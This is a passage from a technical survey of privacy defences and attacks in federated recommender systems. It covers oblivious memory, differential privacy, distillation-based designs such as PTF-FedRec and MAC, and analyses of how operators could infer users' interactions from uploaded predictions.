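FEDORA hides the addresses with oblivious memory. The server stores the embeddings in encrypted blocks arranged as a binary tree. A controller inside the protected hardware assigns each embedding to a random path from the root to a leaf and keeps a private record of the assignments. To fetch one embedding, the controller reads the whole path, takes out the needed block and assigns it to a new random path before writing it back. Someone watching the memory sees reads along random paths, so two requests for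 the same film look unrelated.

This is slow, because every request turns into many reads. FEDORA saves time by fetching each embedding only once per round, however many clients ask for it. That creates a smaller leak. If 100 requests led to a single fetch, the operator would know that everyone wanted the same item. FEDORA therefore picks the number of fetches k at random, with a probability proportional in the simplest case to

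e^(−ε|k − m| / 2),

where m is the true number of different items. Changing one item in one user's history changes m by at most 1, which changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε. If k is too high, the controller makes dummy reads, and if it is too low, some clients miss an embedding they wanted.

On the MovieLens-20M data at ε = 1, only 0.1% of the needed embeddings were missing. The recommender reached an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.710 for one that did not use users' private histories. On Taobao data the gain was much smaller, from 0.590 to 0.597. A round that would otherwise take two minutes took on average 10 to 15% longer with 100,000 requests, and 2 to 2.5 times as long with a million.

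Constant rewriting also wears out the solid-state drives that hold the tree, in as little as two days with an earlier method. At ε = 1, FEDORA made them last at least 21 times as long.

FEDORA's ε covers only the number of memory reads for one item in a history. To hide 100 items together at the same strength, FEDORA has to use ε/100 for each. The ε does not limit what the trained model reveals, although an operator can add separate noise for that. Liu, Xiong and colleagues do not solve the problem of fake users who work with the operator. They ran the prototype on an ordinary processor and assumed a small area of secure memory that current commercial hardware doesn't offer.

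### Noise on the shared part, personal data at home

A user embedding that never leaves the phone needs no noise. The server can publish noisy shared parameters, and each phone can combine them with its own exact data to make personal recommendations. Google's documentation for On-Device Personalization, a system for training models on Android phones, calls this the billboard model because everyone reads the same public notice and draws private conclusions from it.

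In Google's design, a trusted distributor sends each phone the parameters it needs without revealing which ones. The phones return their updates to a trusted aggregator in protected hardware, which adds them up, adds noise and passes only the result to the app's developer. The differential privacy guarantee covers all of one person's data over a whole training run, even if the developer and all the other users collude. Google doesn't commit to a value of ε in the documentation.

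Google announced on 17 October 2025 that it would retire On-Device Personalization and several related technologies, citing low adoption and doubts about their value (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). The design still shows how to combine these defences, but app users can't rely on it for protection.

If the user embedding stays on the phone, the phone must also rank the items. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider this impractical for a news service with millions of candidate articles. In PrivateRec, the phone instead sends the server a reduced and noisy form of the user embedding.

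The total noise grows with the number of values sent, so PrivateRec learns a few basic interest vectors, usually three or five, and describes each user as a mixture of them. The phone clips the mixture weights, adds noise and uploads them, and the server uses them to rebuild an approximate user embedding. The phone also replaces some clicked articles at random with a generic one, so it needs less noise.

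Liu, Wang and colleagues compared PrivateRec with the standard method of adding noise to the full gradients and user embeddings. They tested three models on two news datasets, with ε = 10 for both training and serving. With the standard method, the AUC fell to about 0.50, no better than ranking articles at random. PrivateRec's AUC was 0.61 to 0.63 on NewsFeeds, close to the 0.63 of a federated system without noise. On MIND it was 0.57 to 0.59, compared with 0.63 to 0.66 without noise.

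The guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. It applies to a single click in a single exchange, and it weakens with each further exchange. At ε = 10, an observer who was 50% sure that someone had clicked on an article could become 99.995% sure after one exchange.

During training, PrivateRec adds no noise to the gradients, on the argument that anything the phone computes from the noisy weights is already protected. But the gradient for the layers that process the clicked articles also depends on those articles, so it is unclear whether the argument covers the whole upload. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured recommendation quality but did not test the system against attacks.

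### A trial with 22 people

Slokom and Bellogin put several of these defences into a working film recommender in early 2026. For 53 days, 22 participants in six countries received recommendations from a catalogue of 8,807 titles. Their devices trained the model locally, and the system clipped the updates, added Gaussian noise with a stated ε of 2.0 and encrypted them on the way to the aggregator. Participants clicked on 65% of the standard recommendations and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5.

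Slokom and Bellogin don't report δ, how many uploads ε covers, or any attempt to attack the system. If each upload had ε = 2 and a participant uploaded daily for 53 days, the ε values would add up to 106.

The group of 22 people is also very small for this kind of protection. If each upload satisfied ε = 2 on its own, with δ at one in a million and a clipping limit of 1, averaging the 22 uploads would leave noise of roughly 1.1 in every number. The whole update, spread over thousands of numbers, could have a length of at most 1, so the shared model would learn almost nothing. Either the ε refers to something narrower than a whole upload, or the good recommendations came mainly from each device's own data. The click rate can't show which explanation is right, because Slokom and Bellogin did not compare the system with a purely local one.

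Viewing histories stayed on the devices during the trial, but the researchers logged participants' interactions with the app and stored the logs on secure servers. This is normal for a user study, and the participants consented. However, a commercial service that kept similar logs would have much of the information that the noise was supposed to hide.

| Defence | Attacker it stops | What still leaks | Cost |
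|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped noise on uploads | Shadow-model attack, at high noise | No formal limit; repeated uploads help the attacker | 13 to 67% lower Hit@10 at λ = 0.1 |
| Clipped noise on each device | Any attacker, within the limit set by ε | More with every upload | Severe accuracy loss without millions of clients |
| Penalty on item changes | Shadow-model attack, in most tests | Some interactions on Amazon; untested against an attacker who knows of it | From nothing to a fifth of Hit@10 |
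| Decoy items | A server that only lists changed items | Ratings, and items that recur | Some accuracy, or trusted helper clients |
| Homomorphic encryption (FedMF) | A server without the users' key | Everything, if one user shares the key; rated items in the fast version | Up to 96 minutes per pass for 2,560 films |
| Secure aggregation | A passive server studying one upload | Rare items, small groups, requests after training | Extra communication |
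| Oblivious memory (FEDORA) | A server watching which embeddings phones fetch | What the trained model reveals; fake users | Special hardware and longer rounds |
| Noisy interest weights (PrivateRec) | Limited protection for single clicks | Much at ε = 10, and more with each exchange | 1 to 7 points of AUC |
| Trusted aggregator with noise (Google's design) | The developer and other users | What ε allows; flaws in the trusted hardware | Some accuracy; Google has retired the system |

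## How does distillation replace model updates with predictions?

Most of the defences above disguise or encrypt item embeddings that the client still has to upload. Knowledge distillation removes the need to upload them, because one model can learn from another's predictions without receiving its parameters.

### Soft labels and temperature

Engineers first used distillation to make models smaller, by training a small student model to imitate a large teacher model. *Federated Distillation* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method.

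A model that chooses between several answers first calculates a raw score for each one, called a logit. It then turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model predicts which kind of film someone will watch next, and its logits are 4 for a thriller, 2 for a comedy and 0 for a western:

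| Temperature | Thriller | Comedy | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

An ordinary training label would be 1 for the thriller and 0 for the others. The teacher's probabilities, known as soft labels, also show that a comedy is more likely than a western. A higher temperature gives these less likely answers more weight in training.

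The student minimises

L = T² Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i) + α L_hard,

where q is the teacher's soft labels and p the student's. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match. Gradients shrink as the temperature rises, and the factor T² makes up for this. L_hard is the ordinary loss on the true labels, and α sets its weight.

Many recommenders score one item at a time, so each prediction has only two possible outcomes. The student can then use the same loss as in ordinary training, with the teacher's score in place of the label.

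Raising the temperature T makes soft labels more even, but anyone who knows T can still recover the original gap between any two logits, which is T log(p_i / p_j). In the example at T = 4, the gap between the thriller and the comedy is 4 × log(0.506 / 0.307), or 2, the same as in the original logits.

### Predictions on a shared dataset

In the usual form of federated distillation, every client has a copy of the same reference dataset, which contains nobody's private records. A round works like this:

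1. Each client trains its model on its private data.
2. It runs the model on the reference examples and uploads the predictions.
3. The server combines the predictions for each example, usually by averaging them.
4. Each client downloads the result and trains its model to imitate it.

With 5,000 reference images and ten possible labels, a client uploads 50,000 numbers per round. An update to a model with ten million parameters would contain 200 times as many.

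Three early systems follow this plan in different ways. FedMD (2019) uses a labelled reference dataset and averages the clients' logits. DS-FL (2020) uses unlabelled examples, which are easier to find, and sharpens the averaged predictions to raise the probability of the most likely answer. Cronus (2019) replaces the plain average with one that resists outliers, so that a few malicious clients can't control the result.

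### The case for better privacy

Sending fewer numbers gives an attacker less information, because a smaller upload is usually consistent with more possible user histories. Deng and colleagues' results support this, since extra gradients made their attack more effective.

Distillation also changes the server's access from white-box to black-box. A server that receives parameters can inspect each embedding and calculate how a change in the training data would affect it, while a server that receives predictions sees only the model's outputs. The gradient sorting, shadow-model and RAIFLE attacks all compare uploaded parameters with a starting model that the server knows. In federated distillation, the client can keep both its starting model and its trained parameters private, so none of these attacks works without changes.

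In most tasks, sending predictions instead of parameters can't give the server any new information, because a server with a client's whole model could run it on the reference dataset and calculate the predictions itself. The reference examples are also unrelated to the client's records, so the private data can affect the predictions only through what the model has learned.

This argument is strong against sharing whole models but weaker for federated recommenders, which ordinarily keep the user embedding on the device. A predicted score combines the user embedding with an item embedding, so it can reveal something about the user that the ordinary upload leaves out.

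A small upload can still contain a user's complete history. With the best possible compression, a list of which 106 of the 1,682 films in MovieLens-100K someone has watched takes only about 70 bytes, much less than a few hundred predictions. Whether those predictions reveal the history depends on what they are about. Researchers have also attacked FedMD and similar systems in other tasks.

### Why recommenders lack a neutral reference dataset

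Any client's image classifier can predict whether a reference photo shows a cat. A training example for a recommender, however, consists of a user, an item and a label, so a reference dataset would need users as well as items, and real users' records are private. For this reason, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *FedKD* that methods with a shared dataset can't be used for personalised recommendation.

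Sharing only a list of items doesn't solve the problem. A client with one user has one user embedding, so its score for a film is a prediction of that person's taste. If every client scored the same 1,000 films, each upload would be a profile of one person's taste. The average of the uploads would mostly show which films are popular, which doesn't help much with personal recommendations.

If a recommender takes a user's history as input, a client can give it an invented sequence of visits or purchases and send its prediction of the next one. With other recommenders, clients have to send either predictions about real users or something other than predictions.

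### PTF-FedRec

*Hide Your Model* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents PTF-FedRec, a system that sends predictions about real users. It has no reference dataset, and each client uploads scores for items from its own training data.

PTF-FedRec aims first to protect the platform's model. Ordinary federated recommenders send the model to every user, so a competitor could obtain it by posing as a user. Yuan and colleagues argue that companies will not deploy a system that gives away such valuable property. They therefore put a simple neural model on the clients and keep a more advanced one on the server, where nobody else can see its design or parameters. They want to balance this protection with protecting users' data.

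Each round has four steps:

1. The client trains its model on its own positives and sampled negatives, along with any soft labels it has received from the server.
2. The client uploads the IDs and scores of some of the items it trained on. It picks a random selection and swaps a few scores to make the positives harder to identify.
3. The server trains its own model on the uploads from all clients, using the scores as soft labels.
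4. The server sends each client its scores for 30 items that were not in the client's latest upload. Half are the items whose embeddings the server has updated most often, which makes their scores more reliable. The other half are the items with the highest predicted scores for that user.

The experiments ran for up to 20 rounds, with every client taking part in all of them. In each round, clients made five passes over their data, and the server made two over the uploads.

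The choice of the 30 items affects accuracy. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy with NDCG@20, which is higher when more of the withheld items appear in a user's top 20 and when they rank higher. When the server returned random items instead, NDCG@20 fell from 0.178 to 0.167 on MovieLens-100K and from 0.231 to 0.190 on Steam-200K.

The client uploads scores only for items it has trained on because its scores for other items contain little useful information. This restriction removes one of the main protections of the usual form of federated distillation, where the examples that clients score are unrelated to their own data. The uploaded list mixes positives and negatives, as it does when clients send item embeddings.

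Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't fit PTF-FedRec because the server has to match each score to its user. It could work for FedMD, where the server needs only the average prediction for each example.

### Accuracy and message size

Yuan and colleagues compared PTF-FedRec with three federated recommenders that send parameters. FCF is the 2019 system of Ammad-ud-din and colleagues, and FedMF is the encrypted system of Chai and colleagues. MetaMF uses a network on the server to generate a personal set of item embeddings for each user. They also trained three models centrally: the neural model NeuMF and the graph models NGCF and LightGCN. The NDCG@20 scores were:

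| System | MovieLens-100K | Steam-200K | Gowalla (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised NeuMF | 0.154 | 0.207 | 0.018 |
| Centralised NGCF | 0.205 | 0.267 | 0.033 |
| Centralised LightGCN | 0.195 | 0.264 | 0.033 |
| FCF | 0.124 | 0.152 | 0.009 |
| FedMF | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.011 |
| MetaMF | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.011 |
| PTF-FedRec, NeuMF on the server | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.016 |
| PTF-FedRec, NGCF on the server | 0.178 | 0.231 | 0.027 |
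| PTF-FedRec, LightGCN on the server | 0.174 | 0.219 | 0.026 |

The best version of PTF-FedRec, which uses a graph model on the server, scored 0.178 on MovieLens-100K. The best federated baseline scored 0.135, and the same graph model trained centrally scored 0.205. Much of the gain over the baseline comes from the graph model. With NeuMF on the server instead, PTF-FedRec scored 0.148 on MovieLens and beat the best baseline on Steam by only 0.003.

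Graph models work well on the server because it has scores from many users and can find connections between those users. A client has only one user, so it can't do this. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the clients' simple model with a graph model, the results got worse regardless of which model the server used.

PTF-FedRec also sends much less data. These are the average amounts per client in one round:

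| System | MovieLens-100K | Steam-200K | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCF | 0.46 MB | 1.31 MB | 2.59 MB |
| MetaMF | 0.54 MB | 1.63 MB | 3.22 MB |
| FedMF | 7.32 MB | 20.98 MB | 41.43 MB |
| PTF-FedRec | 3.02 KB | 1.21 KB | 1.59 KB |

The formula for PTF-FedRec counts only the client's upload, but the 30 returned scores would add well under 1 KB. The amount of data sent grows with the catalogue in the other systems but with the user's history in PTF-FedRec, which makes PTF-FedRec particularly attractive for services with millions of items.

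PTF-FedRec's accuracy comes with a loss of privacy that the size of its messages doesn't reflect. It trains a complete recommender on the server, which can rank the whole catalogue for every user. The server never receives a client's user embedding, but it learns its own embedding of the user from the client's scores. Even if the server couldn't identify which films someone had watched, it could still predict which films they would like.

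### Distillation between companies

FedPDD (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is designed for two companies that share some users but hold different data about them. The companies can use these users' records as a reference dataset because both already hold them. Each company trains a model on its own data, calculates logits for the shared users' records, adds Gaussian noise and sends the noisy logits to a server. The server averages the two sets, applies a softmax with a temperature of 30 and returns the resulting soft labels.

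Each company then trains on three targets: the true labels, the combined soft labels and the predictions of its own best earlier model. The last two are the "double distillation" in the system's full name. Wan and colleagues simulated two film companies, one using features mainly from MovieLens and the other using features from Rotten Tomatoes. A tenth of the training data overlapped. The models predicted whether a rating would be at least 3. After only five rounds of communication, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.9% for the first company and from 80.4% to 82.9% for the second.

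FedPDD keeps a company's features and parameters from its partner. It doesn't protect users from the companies, which already have the users' data. Each company also continues to send out predictions after training, because the two models score shared users together. Wan and colleagues describe adding noise during training but not at this later stage.

### Distillation between phones

*Model-Agnostic Decentralized Collaborative Learning for On-Device POI Recommendation* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the reference-dataset method to a recommender that suggests the next place to visit. In this system, called MAC, phones run their models on the same sequences of visits and exchange predictions, but no model parameters, with selected "neighbours". Each phone then adjusts its model to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and its neighbours'.

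The server first has to choose the neighbours, so it collects the regions each user has visited and how often the user goes to each category of place. Long and colleagues point out that this is much less sensitive than a full record of movements, but the categories can still be revealing. Belal and colleagues had to attack uploaded models to find people who mostly visited health-related places, whereas a MAC server would receive the proportion of such visits directly if the category labels identify those places.

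The reference sequences can also reveal where people have been. In one method, a user sends her full check-in sequence to a friend who has been to at least one of the same places. The friend's phone cuts both sequences at that place and swaps the parts that follow. If one person went from a café to a station to a clinic, and the other went from a gym to the same station to an office, the new sequences run from the café to the station to the office, and from the gym to the station to the clinic. Neither person made either journey, but the second sequence still contains the real trip from the station to the clinic. The system then removes places outside each sequence's main region and shares the rest with other users.

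A second method generates artificial sequences from statistics on which categories tend to follow each other. This avoids copying real journeys, but the server calculates the statistics from category sequences that all users submit. Long and colleagues found that the spliced sequences gave about the same accuracy as real ones, and the artificial ones slightly lower accuracy.

MAC put the correct next place in its top ten 43.2% of the time on Foursquare data and 48.4% on Weeplace data. A system whose phones swap parameters reached 43.0% and 46.6%. A simpler distillation system, with random neighbours and one public reference dataset, reached 29.2% and 35.8%. MAC differs from this simpler system in several ways, but the gap suggests that some of the information the server collects may be important for accuracy.

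The design doesn't guarantee that predictions on the reference data are immune to leaks of sensitive information, although Long and colleagues describe them that way. If someone nearly always goes from the station to a particular clinic, a well-trained model will give that clinic a high probability after any reference sequence that ends at the station.

### Distillation that still sends parameters

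FedKD runs distillation on each client, where a large teacher model and a small student model learn from the local data and from each other. The client uploads only the student's gradients, and the server averages them as in ordinary federated learning. On Microsoft News data, this cut communication from 2.05 GB to 0.19 GB per client with no loss of accuracy.

The smaller upload still consists of model updates, so Wu and colleagues encrypt the gradients before sending them. But in their design the server has to rebuild the gradients from compressed matrices, average them and compress the result again. This would be very hard to do on encrypted numbers, so in practice the encryption may protect the gradients only on their way to the server.

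The paper's main experiment split the training data from a service with a million users among four clients. An update based on that much data reveals far less about any one person than an update from a single phone would.

*FedSPLIT* (Eren, Richards and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "distillation" even more loosely. Its clients are organisations or groups of users, such as households. Each group trains a matrix factorisation model and sends the server its item embeddings, a bias for each item and the group's average rating. The server looks for patterns that the groups share and returns them. Each group then multiplies its user embeddings by a matrix from the server. *FedSPLIT* calls this single multiplication knowledge distillation, although no model imitates another's predictions.

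A group uploads its average rating first and then uploads only once more, so an operator can't compare uploads from successive rounds. The operator also doesn't know how many people are in a group. However, members have to pool their ratings on one device or an intermediate server. On MovieLens-100K, the method reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 1.00 to 0.78 stars, compared with 0.71 for a centralised model. The groups in this test had between 3 and 30 members, and the method doesn't work for a single user.

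### Codebook distillation

RQFedRec, described in *Dynamic Feature-Embedding Communication via Codebook Distillation for Federated Recommendation* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also sends parameters, but in a compressed form. It represents each item with three code numbers. Each number points to an entry in one of three shared tables, called codebooks, and the sum of the three entries approximates the item's embedding. Two items that share a code also share part of their embeddings, so training on one changes the other.

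The client first trains ordinary item embeddings. It then adjusts its codebooks to minimise the squared distance between each trained embedding e_i and the version rebuilt from the codebooks,

‖e_i − (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)‖²,

where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the entries for that item. The trained embeddings are the teacher and the rebuilt ones are the student. The client uploads the codebooks, and the server averages them and occasionally assigns new codes to the items.

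RQFedRec recommended more accurately than FedMF on all five datasets in Han and colleagues' tests. On MovieLens-100K, its NDCG@10 was 0.353 without any outside information about the films, while FedMF's was 0.320. RQFedRec reduced communication much less than PTF-FedRec did, as its downloads were still 61% to 93% of the size of FedMF's.

Codebooks don't always hide which items a client trained on. In Movies, one of the five datasets, users average about 8 interactions, so a client with one user and four negatives per positive would train on about 40 of the 20,000 items. If the client starts from the codebooks it received, at most 40 of the 4,096 entries in each codebook will change. If codes are assigned randomly, the chance that all three of an untrained item's entries change is about one in a million. The server knows every item's codes, so it could list the 40 trained items almost exactly.

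This calculation doesn't apply directly to the published tests, where each client held the data of about 170 Movies users. Codes that group similar items would also produce more false matches. Han and colleagues did not test an attack, but they argue that RQFedRec can use the same protections as the system it builds on, for example by fitting the codebooks to item embeddings that already contain noise.

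The black-box argument applies to predictions, so it offers no support for the privacy of FedKD, FedSPLIT or RQFedRec. The six designs send the following:

| Design | Client | What leaves the client | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTF-FedRec | One user's device | IDs and scores of some trained items | Server |
| FedPDD | A company | Noisy logits for shared users' records | Server |
| MAC | One user's device | Visited regions and category habits; predictions on reference sequences; full check-in sequences in one version | Server; neighbours; friends |
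| FedKD | A holder of many users' data, in the tests | Compressed gradients of a small model | Server |
| FedSPLIT | A group or organisation | Item embeddings, item biases and an average rating | Server |
| RQFedRec | A device or a group of users | Codebooks that approximate the item embeddings | Server |

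## Can a user's interactions be read from uploaded predictions?

PTF-FedRec's clients upload scores for items they trained on, and an operator can find nearly all the positives by sorting those scores. Yuan and colleagues, who designed the system, call this the Top Guess Attack. It takes three steps:

1. The operator sorts the items in one client's upload by score.
2. The operator works out what share of them should be positive from the sampling ratio, which the server normally sets. With four negatives for each positive, the share is one in five.
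3. The operator names the top fifth as the user's interactions.

If a client trained on 100 positives and 400 negatives, the operator guesses that the 100 items with the highest scores are the positives. When clients uploaded scores for everything they had trained on, this attack's F1 was 0.984 on MovieLens-100K, 0.984 on Steam-200K and 0.971 on Gowalla. Because the operator guesses as many items as there are positives, these F1 scores mean that about 98% of its guesses were right on the first two datasets and 97% on the third.

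Sending predictions instead of parameters therefore gave almost no protection by itself. RAIFLE, the best attack on shared parameters, reached about the same F1 on MovieLens (0.983), but it had to simulate the client's training repeatedly, while an operator who receives predictions only has to sort a list.

Uploaded predictions can leak a user's interactions because training pushes the scores of positive items towards 1 and those of negative items towards 0. A client that has learned its training data well gives these items scores close to their labels, so uploading the scores protects privacy little better than uploading the labels.

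### Noise, sampling and score swapping

Yuan and colleagues tested three ways to protect the scores:

- Noise. The client adds a random number to every score.
- Sampling. In each round, the client uploads a random share of its positives, between 10% and 100%, with one to four negatives for each. The operator no longer knows what share of the list is positive.
- Sampling and swapping. The client also picks a tenth of its positives from among those with high scores, and exchanges their scores with those of negatives.

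Each cell gives the attack's F1 and then the recommender's NDCG@20, with a graph model on the server:

| Protection | MovieLens-100K | Steam-200K | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 / 0.191 | 0.984 / 0.249 | 0.971 / 0.028 |
| Noise | 0.587 / 0.150 | 0.842 / 0.218 | 0.678 / 0.025 |
| Sampling | 0.517 / 0.183 | 0.471 / 0.241 | 0.494 / 0.027 |
| Sampling and swapping | 0.454 / 0.178 | 0.402 / 0.231 | 0.424 / 0.027 |

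Noise reduced NDCG by 11% to 21% but left the attack with an F1 of 0.84 on Steam. Noise changes every score a little, so the positives still rank above the negatives if they started far above them. Sampling lowered the attack's F1 much further and reduced NDCG by only 2% to 4%. Sampling and swapping together reduced NDCG by 5% to 8%.

To compare the methods, Yuan and colleagues divided the fall in the attack's F1 by the fall in NDCG. On MovieLens, this ratio was 62 for sampling, 40 for sampling with swapping and 10 for noise. They conclude that both of their own methods reduce recommendation quality less than noise does for the same protection.

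### How much of the fall is protection?

An attack's F1 can fall because more of its guesses are wrong or because it recovers less of the user's history. Sampling reduces how much the attack recovers, so F1 falls even if every guess is right.

Suppose the client with 100 positives uploads half of them, with two negatives for each. The operator receives 50 positives and 100 negatives, and guesses that 30 of the 150 items, a fifth, are positives. If the positives still have the highest scores, all 30 guesses are right and precision is 1. But the operator has found only 30 of the user's 100 positives, so recall is 0.3 and F1 is 0.46. The low F1 looks like good protection, even though every guess was right.

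A calculation that isn't in the paper shows what to expect on average. Let β be the share of positives that the client uploads and γ the number of negatives it sends with each. The operator's guesses then amount to a fraction

r = β(1 + γ) / 5

of the user's positives. Since γ is at most 4, the operator never names more items than there are positives in the upload. With a perfect ordering, precision is therefore 1, recall is r, and

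F1 = 2r / (1 + r).

This averages 0.52 over β from 0.1 to 1 and γ from 1 to 4. The measured scores were 0.517, 0.471 and 0.494. Sampling may therefore have done little except withhold some of the positives in each round.

The comparison depends on how Yuan and colleagues calculated recall, which they don't specify. If they counted only the positives in the upload, a perfect ordering would give an average F1 of 0.81, and the measured scores would mean that sampling had caused many wrong guesses. Sampling is unlikely to have done so, because a random subset of the scores keeps the same order. The model that produced an F1 of 0.98 on the full list should sort a random part of it about equally well.

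The paper's other tests also suggest that positives the clients didn't upload lowered the attack's score. The attack's F1 rose when clients uploaded a larger share of their positives, but it should have stayed about the same if only uploaded positives counted. In another test, clients always sent four negatives for each positive, the ratio the attack assumes. If only uploaded positives counted, F1 should then have been about 0.9 even with swapping, but the charts of these tests go no higher than about 0.65.

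A third possibility is that the operator named as many items as the user has positives, however short the upload was. A perfect ordering would then give an average F1 of about 0.56, and the wrong guesses would come only from naming too many items.

Swapping makes some of the operator's guesses wrong. If a tenth of the positives swap scores with negatives and nothing else changes, the F1 should fall by 10% to 15%, depending on how high the swapped scores are. The measured falls were 12%, 15% and 14%. On this estimate, 85% to 90% of the operator's guesses are still right.

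This changes the comparison with noise. In the noise test, the client uploaded its whole list and the operator named as many items as there were positives, so F1 equals the share of correct guesses, which was 59% on MovieLens. Sampling with swapping had a lower F1 (0.454), but each film the operator named would be much more likely to be correct. A user who wants to hide one embarrassing film might be better off with noise, at least if the client uploads only once.

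Random guessing on the sampled uploads would score about 0.15, so even 0.40 is far above chance. Sampling can also make the list itself more revealing. If a client sends one negative with each positive, interactions make up half of the uploaded items, compared with a fifth of the items it trained on.

### What a better attacker could do

The Top Guess Attack is poorly suited to sampled uploads because it always selects a fifth of the list. An operator could instead look for a gap in the scores. If one group of items scores close to 1 and the rest score close to 0, the operator can select the whole first group without knowing the ratio. With a perfect ordering and a clear gap, this method would raise the average F1 for a single upload from 0.52 to 0.67. Yuan and colleagues didn't report how the scores were distributed, but the weak effect of noise on Steam suggests the gap there is wide.

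Pooling a client's uploads across rounds would help the operator more, because clients chose a new random selection of items in each of up to 20 rounds and the server already knows whose scores it receives.

This example assumes for simplicity that all 106 films watched by an average MovieLens user are in the training data. The client uploads each watched film in 55% of rounds on average, or 11 rounds in 20. It samples a given unwatched film as a negative in 27% of rounds and uploads about a third of its negatives, so it uploads that film in about 9% of rounds, or roughly 2 in 20.

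An operator who named every film that appeared at least seven times would find about 104 of the 106 watched films and include about two wrong ones. The F1 would be 0.98, the same as with no protection. This method doesn't use the scores, so swapping them makes no difference. Steam and Gowalla have larger catalogues and shorter histories, so the same unused item would reappear even less often.

This estimate is also a calculation, not the result of an attack. It assumes that clients draw new negatives in each round, as the paper's notation implies. If a client reused one selection of positives and negatives, the positives it left out would stay on the device, but the operator could still separate the positives it sent from the negatives. Unless the client swapped the same items each time, repeated uploads would also weaken the swaps, because a positive that usually scores 0.9 would stand out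 despite an occasional low score.

Yuan and colleagues did not test an attacker who combines predictions from multiple rounds or one who adapts to sampling and swapping. No outside team appears to have published an attack on PTF-FedRec.

### Sending sequences instead of scores

The same group later designed *PTF-FSR* (2024), a version for recommenders that predict the next item from the order of earlier ones. Clients upload item sequences instead of scores, partly because scores "may contain additional information" that could compromise privacy.

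The client replaces a random share of the items in the user's real sequence. It draws each replacement from the items it trained on and favours those that its model scores highly. The designers found that replacing the whole sequence damaged the recommendations too much, even with a very lenient privacy setting. They argue that the server can't identify the real interactions because these are mixed with replacements.

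That argument is weaker when a client uploads more than once. Suppose a user bought a case, a charger, a tripod and a cable, and the client replaces a different half of the sequence each time:

| Upload | First item | Second item | Third item | Fourth item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | case | headset | tripod | mount |
| 2 | battery | charger | speaker | cable |
| 3 | case | charger | lens | stylus |
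| 4 | holder | strap | tripod | cable |

The most common item in each position gives the real sequence. The client favours high-scoring items, so actual replacements would repeat more often than these. An operator might therefore need more uploads and would make some mistakes.

To learn from the noisy sequences, the server already compares each user's two latest uploads during training and adjusts its model so that both give a similar picture of the user's taste. This works well for recommendations. On the Amazon phone data, one version placed the withheld item in the top 20 for 9.7% of users, compared with 8.7% for the same type of model trained centrally. Comparing the uploads doesn't reveal which items are real, but it relies on the same fact a pooling attack would use, that the real items and preferences persist while the replacements change.

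The main results of *PTF-FSR* cover recommendation quality and message size. The two measures it names for its experiments, a hit ratio and NDCG, describe recommendation quality and cannot show how many real interactions an operator could identify. Yuan, Yang and colleagues have released their code, so an outside team could test the pooling attack directly. Clients also have to keep sending disguised sequences after training, because the server makes the recommendations.

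### The tests of FedPDD and FedSPLIT

Wan and colleagues measured how noise on the uploaded predictions affects accuracy in FedPDD, the system for two companies with shared users. They varied the privacy budget ε from 10 (least noise) to 0.05 (most noise). The noise reduced the accuracy of the companies' own models by at most 1.53% and that of their joint predictions by at most 1.30%. At every tested ε above 0.05, the models were still better than those the companies had trained alone.

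This shows that FedPDD can tolerate a lot of noise, but Wan and colleagues didn't run an attack to measure how much an operator could learn from the noisy predictions. The loss may also be small because each company's model has two other training targets and can do reasonably well even if the combined predictions are mostly noise.

Eren and colleagues attacked FedSPLIT, in which groups of users share item embeddings and biases. Their attacker has a group's upload and knows the group's size and some of its members' ratings. The attacker keeps the uploaded item embeddings fixed, finds user embeddings that fit the known ratings, and multiplies the two to predict the remaining ratings.

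Eren and colleagues gave the attacker between 5% and 100% of the group's ratings, in steps of 5%. They tested three versions, in which the attacker knew all the ratings by some users, all the ratings of some films, or individual ratings scattered across the group. When the attacker knew films or individual ratings, its reconstruction improved almost in proportion to how much it knew. The reconstruction never became exact, even with all the ratings, because the embeddings are too short to reproduce every detail. They count this as extra privacy.

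The test is weak evidence of what the upload reveals. An attacker who knows every rating has nothing left to reconstruct, so the error in that case doesn't protect anyone. The test doesn't compare the other cases with an attacker who has the same background knowledge but no upload, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the shared embeddings and how much from the ratings the attacker was given.

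The test also measures only how well the attacker recovers the values of ratings, and not whether it can tell which films a group has rated. FedSPLIT's training rule suggests that this second task could be very easy. At each step, the client updates every number h in a film's embedding to

h × (Σ w r) / (Σ w r̂ + c h),

where the sums cover the group members who rated the film. Here r is a member's rating, r̂ is the predicted rating, w is the matching number in that member's user embedding, and c is a small constant. If nobody in the group has rated the film, the top of the fraction is zero, so the film's embedding becomes zero at the first step and stays there.

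If the software follows this published rule for the whole catalogue, the server can list the films a group has rated by finding the nonzero embeddings. The list wouldn't show which member rated which film. The leak would matter more for a household of three than for a large organisation, because the household's list would be close to a family viewing history.

### Visited places from predictions on reference sequences

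MAC, the place recommender in which phones exchange predictions, should be harder to attack than PTF-FedRec because its predictions are about shared reference sequences and not the user's own training data. Long, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Trajectory Inference Attack and Defense in Decentralized POI Recommendation*, showed that a participant who receives these predictions can still work out many of the places a user has visited. (POI stands for point of interest, such as a shop or a clinic.)

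The attacker first turns the predictions back into a model. It trains a shadow model Θ′ to minimise

Σ ‖Θ′(X) − Θ(X)‖²,

where X runs over the reference sequences, Θ(X) is the victim's prediction and Θ′(X) is the shadow model's. This is distillation again, with the victim's model as the teacher and the attacker's as the student. The attacker then continues as if it had received the model itself:

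1. It divides the city into five regions and measures how far the embeddings of the places in each one have moved from their starting distribution. It treats the regions with the largest changes as the ones the user visited.
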